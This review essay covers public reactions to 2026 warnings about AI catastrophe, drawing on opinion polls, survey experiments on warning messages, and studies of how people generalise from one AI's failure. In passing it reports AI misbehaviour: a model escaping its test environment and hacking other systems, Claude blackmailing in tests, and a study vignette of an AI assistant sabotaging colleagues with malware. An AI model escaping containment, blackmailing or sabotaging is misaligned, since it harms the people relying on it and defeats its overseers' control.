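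Investors might react differently, because they may care more about how powerful the technology is than about whether people like it. They may also assume that the catastrophe is unlikely or that somebody will prevent it. This is the most plausible form of the marketing argument, but public opinion polls cannot test it.

The marketing explanation also fits some speakers better than others. Amodei speaks for a company that needs customers and investors, so a warning from him could be both sincere and useful to the business. Hubinger works for the same company, but "we have no plan" is poor marketing. The explanation fits Coxon worst, because he left the industry and gave up his stake. His posts may still have made AI sound powerful, but he had no obvious way to profit from that.

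Serazio also compares the warnings to an open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause on more powerful AI. The signatories warned of "profound risks" without saying when they would arrive, so three and a half years without a catastrophe do not refute the warning. The comparison could still lead readers to think that they have heard all this before and nothing happened.

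The warnings of 2026 mentioned dates, and readers could easily misjudge the warnings later. If Hubinger's figure is 10% and he is right, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and many people would then remember his warning as a false alarm. Amodei gave six months, which end in March 2027, as the earliest that rogue agents might take over the internet. If March passes without a takeover, that would not prove him wrong, but it would be easy to report as if it did.

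### What the September polls asked

The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These groups total 63%, which matches the figure in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*.

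Other reports rounded this up to "about two thirds", a difference of nearly four percentage points, which is more than the poll's 2.2-point margin of error. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

"Terrified" is too strong. The largest of the three groups that make up the 63% chose "moderate", a word people could use for a chance of one in three or one in fifty. The top answer is also ambiguous. Talking Points Memo took it to mean that humanity's end is almost certain, but someone could be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while doubting that it will.

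Three more polls followed within about three weeks: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults, and a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes the AP and NORC survey.

| Poll | Published | The danger | The pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 48% would pause, 31% would continue |
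| CBS News | 18 September | most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 47% would slow down, 30% would stop until experts can evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | about 80% think it extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | 64% say "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

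The polls seem to give different results on whether Americans want to stop AI development, probably mostly because they offered different choices. Politico's respondents could say either that AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause, or that companies should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and slowing down was the most popular. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

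The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll also reflects concern about more than the danger Coxon and Amodei described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use a capable chatbot can be very concerned about human survival without believing that any AI will escape control. But the 52% may also worry about rogue agents. When CBS asked about AI acting on its own, without making people choose between dangers, most were worried.

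### Distrusting the speakers and believing the danger

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Yet 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views (73 plus 74, minus 100).

Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Most people agree with the leaders that AI is dangerous, but the Quinnipiac figures suggest they may have other reasons for believing it.

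Distrust usually didn't mean suspecting a sales trick either. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the leaders meant the warnings as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. The two answers aren't mutually exclusive, since someone who agrees with Serazio could honestly choose either. But the share of people who distrusted the leaders in the other poll was nearly three times the share who suspected marketing in Politico's. If both polls are roughly right, at least a fifth of Americans think the leaders mean what they say and still don't trust them.

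A person can consistently distrust an AI company and believe its warnings. Suppose the company that sold the nurse's hospital its bed-assigning agent admits that a later version might escape its control. If the nurse considers the company greedy and careless, she has good reason to doubt its safety promises but little reason to doubt this admission, and the company's carelessness makes an accident more likely. Her distrust would count against the warning only if she thought the company had something to gain by exaggerating, which is why the marketing argument matters.

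The nurse is judging how careful the company is, as well as its expertise and honesty. Dror Walter and colleagues asked about prudence separately when they surveyed a representative panel of US adults about scientists, along with credibility, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* summarises the study.

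People rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. In particular, they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain the low ratings, since they did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025 even though more people encountered AI in daily life.

This helps explain how distrust and belief can go together. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless already accepts much of what Coxon said about them. But the study was about scientists, while Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, whom people may judge more harshly. Walter and colleagues also measured general impressions, not reactions to a warning. Only a survey experiment could test whether the same warning would persuade more people if it came from Coxon than from Amodei.

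A person can find the danger easy to imagine without hearing about it from AI leaders or having any opinion of Amodei. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said "People relate to that."

Political leaders had limited influence too, at least on this question. President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk, but 60% of his 2024 voters told Politico they saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. Walter and colleagues had likewise found that opinions of AI science were less divided by party than opinions of climate science. The parties differed more on what to do. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

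### Concern before September

Americans were already growing more worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that people were using AI more but viewing it less favorably, and that more were concerned than excited. Trust in AI was already low. The rise in concern among liberals that YouGov reported was part of a change under way since 2023.

Quinnipiac asked one relevant question both before and after the warnings. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The intense publicity in between apparently did not alter these expectations. It could still have changed people's views on extinction, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and fear what its successors might do.

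Politico's 63% is hard to compare with the poll by The Argument, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Calling extinction "likely" is a much stronger claim than seeing "at least a moderate risk" of it, and even the 37% who told Politico that the risk was significant or almost certain had not necessarily called extinction likely. Politico also polled all adults, not only registered voters, and The Argument ran its poll from 29 May to 3 June, three months before the resignation.

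Even if the polls had asked identical questions, comparing them would not have isolated the effect of the warnings. One was taken in early June, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken into real systems, and the other in mid-September, after those announcements and Coxon's resignation. Any rise in concern could have come from the break-ins, the researchers' warnings, or both.

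## Headlines and arguments tested on the public

Polls could not isolate the effect of the September 2026 warnings, but a survey experiment can measure a warning's effect because researchers choose at random who reads it. Only a few researchers have tested AI warnings on the public, and not all of them assigned people to groups at random. Some asked whether a catastrophe was possible or likely, and others asked which message would make people act.

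### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data so that they could not quietly drop any that failed.

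In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

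Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This question comes close to measuring plausibility, but it mixes what AI could do with what it will do. They noticed this flaw, and in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

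The catastrophe headlines modestly increased concern about existential risks. On the "capable of causing" question, people who had read them rated these risks higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the difference was 0.31 points but was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of 69 tests would appear significant by chance even if there were no real effects.

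The catastrophe headlines did not consistently lower belief in present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms (0.18 points on the five-point scale). In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This was the only sign that the headlines distracted from present harms, and it was borderline after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

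In the study by Hou and colleagues, articles on catastrophic risk worsened readers' opinion of AI's effect on society but seemed to make little or no difference to whether they thought AI would replace human workers.

People in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. But the questions were about likelihood and impact, not worry, and people rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Those ratings are strange if people took extinction literally, since nothing could have a larger impact. Perhaps many of them gave a high score to anything that sounded serious.

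The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from having extinction in mind when answering. YouGov's respondents likewise seemed more concerned about a danger after the pollster named it. The headlines also all took the same side, with no sceptical reply, which is not how most people encounter warnings in the news.

### An objection as a cue

The most interesting result in the 2024 AI Impacts surveys, which the group found by accident, concerns what happens when a sceptic does answer. AI Impacts had collected ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know whether the public would dislike the same ones its own researchers found weak. It polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. The write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes this as a "small and scrappy poll", done without careful analysis or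 error checking.

Each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the wording of the arguments. One argument, which compares AI to a new species, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so AI will come to dominate humans if it surpasses them in these abilities.

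In the main round people saw the argument alone. Their estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24% and a median of 11%. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The small gap between those who raised their estimate and those who lowered it could be due to chance. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would turn up roughly one time in fifteen.

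In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 didn't change them. This confused AI Impacts, because people often lowered their estimates while calling the argument fairly compelling. The group eventually suspected that the counterarguments it had listed under each argument had lowered the estimates. When it removed them, estimates went up overall.

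These counterarguments varied in substance. Against the species argument, for example, AI Impacts pointed out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Another counterargument was only that AI would not necessarily tend to have harmful goals, which anyone who had thought briefly about the subject would already know.

One commenter on the survey called this the "mere existence of a counterargument" effect and found it embarrassing for humanity. On this account, people who cannot weigh an argument about AI look instead at whether anyone objects to it. They take an objection as a sign that somebody informed is unconvinced, and if they see no reply, they may assume none exists. This would explain how someone could find an argument compelling and still come away less worried. They would be judging by the state of the debate, much as Goldman's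 novice looks at which side other experts take.

Using an objection this way is sensible up to a point. But nearly everyone already knows that people disagree about AI, so learning of one more objection should not change anyone's view much, or outweigh an argument they have just rated as good.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but weak. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about one time in eighty, so something probably lowered people's estimates. The objections themselves may have done so, since some are good enough to justify a lower estimate. AI Impacts also compared successive rounds of a survey rather than random halves of one group, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. A better test would give one random group the argument alone, a second group the argument plus a sentence saying some experts disagree, and a third group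 the argument plus a real objection. If the added sentence lowered estimates as much as the objection did, people would be using disagreement itself as a cue.

The same commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. This might cancel the effect of seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument. It could also reverse the result again, if people tend to agree with the last argument they see.

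### What the answers depended on

The answer format also affected people's estimates in the AI Impacts surveys. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. AI Impacts suspects that the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of those changes were probably not changes of mind.

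The compellingness ratings are even harder to trust. AI Impacts gave some people a dummy argument, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third out of eleven arguments for compellingness, perhaps because people agreed that AI will make music. It ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates, so by that measure people did notice that it was no reason to expect doom. Another participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

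The argument from expert opinion, which some campaigners rely on, did worst at raising estimates. Respondents read that the median member of several expert groups put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 0.4% and 5%, but the average respondent had just said 24%. Someone who respects experts should lower their estimate after reading that, as one commenter also guessed, so the result doesn't show that people ignore experts. An argument quoting only the researchers who give double-digit odds might have done better.

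The arguments that raised estimates most were about people and their institutions: humans using AI to impose outcomes that others would hate, AI helping people develop dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments in which AI itself becomes the adversary came next. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about human misuse of AI than about AI agents acting on their own. The differences between arguments are imprecise, however, because only about 45 people read each of the eleven in the main round.

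### Messages that make people act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues tested which warnings 1,063 Americans said would move them to act, and they describe the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

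Of the six topics tested, jobs scored highest on average, and children also scored very well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling everything important. But the scores are only relative, so a message can move people a good deal and still come last if the other 17 move them more. Respondents also didn't have to decide whether they believed any of the messages. A respondent could be sure that AI might kill everyone and still pick the message about jobs, because she thinks a petition could protect jobs but can't imagine one stopping a superintelligence. Similarly, among people who rejected the 2023 statement, more told Rethink Priorities that other problems came first than denied the danger.

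Trippenbach's team says it wanted to mobilise people. It considers extinction a real risk but thinks that direct warnings about it have failed to build a movement. It plans to campaign on everyday harms and hopes that the resulting rules, such as safety tests before a model's release, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This goal doesn't make the scores wrong, but it explains why the team asked about petitions rather than belief. The test also predates the break-ins and resignations of 2026, which may have made extinction a more effective campaign theme.

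The team offers three explanations for the low score: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It concedes that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI warnings specifically.

Its own results don't fit the third explanation perfectly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about extinction, although hardly any American has experience of such weapons. One of the worst messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," was concrete and personal, and it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The subject seems to have mattered more than whether the message told a story. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs also tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which makes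 jobs a less obvious route to political action than the scores suggest.

### Bringing a danger closer

Other studies better test whether people find a danger more convincing when it is close to their daily lives, though not all of them concern AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own future with the help of a language model that had some facts about their lives. In the first experiment (1,007 people), the story was about the writer facing a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the writer's day. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same subject, or used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

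In both experiments, the personal story made the problem feel closer than the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but by only 0.16 for science funding, where it was not clearly higher than among people who had written about topics such as celebrities. The two experiments also asked different policy questions, so the real difference between the subjects may be smaller. Still, a danger can evidently come to feel personal without changing what people want done about it.

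Forecasts that AI would replace workers sooner did not worry people more in an experiment that UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided a sample of 2,440 Americans into groups and told them that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps, the researchers thought, because it sounded more credible. None of the dates made much difference to the policies people supported.

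So a warning that the danger is closer can sound more urgent but less plausible. In 2024, "within two years" may have sounded like hype. It might sound less so now, so the experiment is worth repeating.

A story about something that has already happened avoids this trade-off, and some evidence suggests that it helps. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The late July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants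 had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

This is the closest anyone has come to comparing a warning with a failure story, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The company gives no scores or group sizes, and it was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules. It also changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001* and several *Star Trek* episodes. They still took the incident seriously, possibly because the script had mentioned the resemblance to fiction before they could.

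In the July round, people backed all six proposed regulatory policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, also offers anecdotal evidence for concrete stories. Wilson, a campaigner, gave 100 people one of four short texts. A made-up story about humans gradually losing control of AI increased concern most, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). A text about experts' fears came second, at 1.52. With 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

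### Newcomers and experts at a book talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience immediately before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys.

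People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody outside the companies interfered with them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same answer range, out of seven, both times. Most of those who changed ranges had heard little about the subject.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
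|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The overall pattern is better supported, and it matches the results of Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that personal stories also tended to have more effect on people who knew less about the subject. People who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. An hour's talk is weak grounds for that added confidence, particularly when the main speaker argues for one side.

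The audience also heard objections, which Kestin had collected from colleagues and put to Soares. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, unlike in the first AI Impacts round, possibly because Soares was there to reply, whereas the objections in the survey went unanswered. That would fit the idea that people treat an unanswered objection as a cue, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two audiences had so little else in common.

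The main problem is that the audience was self-selected. These people chose to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and before it started their median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts survey. Someone who finds the idea ridiculous would have stayed at home. The finding that 60% of newcomers became more worried therefore can't be used to predict how the same talk would affect a random sample of Americans.

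Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high. Those who stayed knew what answer Soares was hoping for, which could have influenced their answers even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people.

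### How large the effects were and how long they lasted

The studies used different scales, so the last column of this table shows each average change divided by the full length of its scale, as a crude comparison.

| Study | What people got | Average change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | five headlines | 0.25–0.28 on a 1–5 scale, 0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 3–7% |
| AI Impacts, main round | one short argument | 1.3 points on a 0–100% scale | about 1% |
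| Harvard event | an hour of talk and questions | 6 points on a 0–100% scale | 6% |

The message test doesn't belong in this comparison because it compared messages with each other and didn't measure changes in people's views. The Harvard figure doesn't show that a talk is about as effective as five headlines, because the audiences and questions differed. None of these warnings greatly changed the average person's beliefs.

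Wilson reports a much higher figure, with 79% of readers saying they were more concerned after about three minutes. This is probably because the two studies asked different questions. AI Impacts asked for an estimate twice and found that about 20% of the answers went up. Wilson asked people once, afterwards, whether the text had made them more concerned, and offered three ways of saying "more" and one of saying "less". A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging. Campaigners who test their own messages this way will tend to overestimate how many of them work.

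None of these studies followed people beyond a single session, so they don't show whether the effects last the months or years between one AI scare and the next. The longest gap between a person's first and last answers was a little over an hour, in the Harvard study.

One result of the Harvard survey suggests that such effects may fade. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. The talk raised the newcomers' estimates, and if such increases were permanent, the well-informed should have started out higher. Perhaps their alarm had faded, or they had heard good objections. But the newcomers who chose to attend may have been unusually worried already, which would hide any lasting effect on the others.

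## How people generalise from one AI's mistake

A failure story is usually about one system, while a warning is about AI in general or about systems that nobody has built yet. How a story affects people's response to later warnings therefore depends partly on whether they treat one system's failure as evidence about others. Experiments suggest that they do, often more readily than they judge people in general by one person's mistake, though what they conclude depends on the kind of mistake.

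### A wrong calculation in Michigan

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung used 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people to test whether people hold an algorithm's error against other algorithms more than they hold a person's error against other people. Most of the experiments concerned government services, and several used real news stories. In one story, an algorithm in Arkansas cut the weekly home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours to 32.

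In one experiment, 502 participants first read that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. Half then read that Michigan had used an algorithm to calculate benefits and that a state review had found most of its calculations wrong. The other half read the same story about a person. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Arkansas was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, although nothing in the story connected the two states.

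Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike than people. Psychologists have long found that people see members of groups they don't belong to as similar to one another, and participants in a separate survey clearly did not count algorithms as part of their own group. If algorithms are all much alike, a fault in one is a good reason to expect a fault in another. In the Michigan experiment, participants rated the similarity of such algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing the same work at 4.46. This perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between algorithm and person, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

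That analysis can't establish the cause, because participants rated similarity after making their predictions and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Another experiment, with 403 people, gives better evidence because the researchers changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states rely on different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person was 0.89 points among people who did not read this, but only 0.19 among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. The note about contractors was blunt, though, and a passing remark in a news article might have much less effect.

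Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the experiments do not show what people expected beforehand. Perhaps they already thought algorithms were worse than clerks at this work. The contractor experiment counts against this explanation, since people who simply distrust algorithms would have little reason to stop distrusting them when they learn that the algorithms differ.

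Technical knowledge did little to reduce the gap. Among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, the gap was 0.52 points. It was 0.51 in a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, though the two groups read different stories. In the Michigan experiment, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms had no detectable relation to the size of the gap. In another experiment, the gap was larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

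Longoni and colleagues consider the generalisation mostly unwarranted, because agencies build their own systems or hire different contractors. Their argument is fair for benefit calculators but weaker for chatbots. After Claude's blackmail, researchers tested other companies' models and found the same behaviour, so a reader who assumed in May 2025 that Claude was not the only one would have been right.

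*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replicates the main result in four experiments but explains it differently. It argues that people generalise because AI seems inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. This explains why people would expect the same system to fail again. It explains why they expect a different system to fail only if they also believe that AIs share this weakness, so the two explanations may be partly the same.

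In an experiment with 304 people, those who read about an algorithm's failure rated another algorithm as less likely to err if it would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.30) than if it would decide alone (5.39). Those who read about a person's failure and judged another person gave a rating of 4.60. But a human supervisor may also take the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, they trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not detectably change. If that pattern is common, people will learn little about AI from failures in which a human was nominally in charge, even when the AI caused them.

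### One assistant's sabotage

Many of the failure stories that frighten people involve apparent malice rather than an error such as a miscalculated benefit. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's wrongdoing affects what people expect of others. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant followed standard procedure and downloaded software for its work. In the other, it downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble.

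Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do bad things, such as disobeying instructions by breaking the law. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second study, which had 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the groups were all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much wrongdoing people expected from each group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

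| Group | After normal behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of other assistants of its kind, whether AI or human, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. In the second study, an AI's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs and believe that AIs deserved less moral concern, while a human's sabotage hardly affected their view of humanity.

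Even after reading about the sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans, which the "double standard" in the title can obscure. They had started with a much better opinion of AIs, and one story removed a good part of that advantage.

Manoli and colleagues did not test why this happened. They suggest, like Longoni and colleagues, that AIs seem more alike than people do. They also suggest that people have had too little experience of AI to hold settled views about its morals, which is at least as plausible. Someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one bad human assistant, but if they have never considered whether software could be spiteful, they learn a lot from one example. If inexperience is the reason, single incidents should matter less as people gain experience of AI. If the reason is that AIs seem alike, experience will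 help only if people learn to tell one AI from another.

The first study seems to conflict with the Michigan experiment, in which people generalised more from an algorithm than from a person. Manoli and colleagues propose that human assistants seem alike because they share an occupation, but the people calculating benefits in the Michigan experiment also shared one. The studies' different methods may partly explain the conflict. If Manoli and colleagues had tested only the sabotage version, as Longoni and colleagues tested only failures, the ratings of 3.93 and 3.49 would have looked like clear evidence that people generalise more from chatbots. Comparing both ratings with those for normal behaviour makes that conclusion much less certain.

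Unlike the first study, the second gave the assistant a name, used broader groups, and had everyone rate both AIs and humans. Any of these changes could have kept people's opinion of humans in general from falling. The researchers also measured expected immorality, which isn't the same as fear. A person can think an AI would cheat and lie without thinking it could do much damage.

### Mistakes a human wouldn't make

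When a person fails at something easy, others tend to conclude that the person isn't very able. This reasoning is sound for pupils, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strong pupil fails an easy problem 5% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a weak pupil fails them 30% and 90% of the time. A teacher starts out thinking a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the pupil fails the easy problem, the teacher should now think there is about an 86% chance that the pupil is weak, because weak pupils fail it six times as often as strong ones. If the pupil fails the hard problem instead, the chance is only 60%, because weak pupils fail it only one and a half times as often.

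Judging AI by what humans find difficult can mislead people, because problems that are easy for them may not be easy for a machine. ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this tendency "human projection". In its model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI is λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its actual difficulty for AI). A λ of 0 means the person judges the difficulty for AI accurately, and a λ of 1 means they judge the AI entirely as if it were human.

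For their laboratory test, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used answered 82% correctly, and it did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. But when 911 people predicted how well it would do, their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of adults who got a problem wrong.

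Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then gave a new estimate. When ChatGPT had failed the other problem, estimates fell by an extra 0.076 percentage points for each point easier that problem was. The easy and hard problems were about 68 points apart in difficulty, so failing an easy problem lowered estimates by roughly 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, which is a small effect. The difference was larger for successes, since by the same calculation, solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than solving an easy one.

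How the researchers presented the AI also mattered. In a further experiment, 117 people practised assigning easy and hard problems to either a human or an AI. The AI was better than humans at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones. At the end, 34% of those who knew the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who knew it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Human-like wording made little difference to people's opinions of AI in the study by Hou and colleagues, but it may still affect what people infer from an AI's performance.

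Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field test with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its usual mistake is to give good advice that answers a different question. The researchers split 905 current or expectant parents into two groups and showed them five real exchanges, with three useful answers followed by two useless ones. One group's useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, and the other group's were stranger. For example, if a parent asked which car seat brand to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

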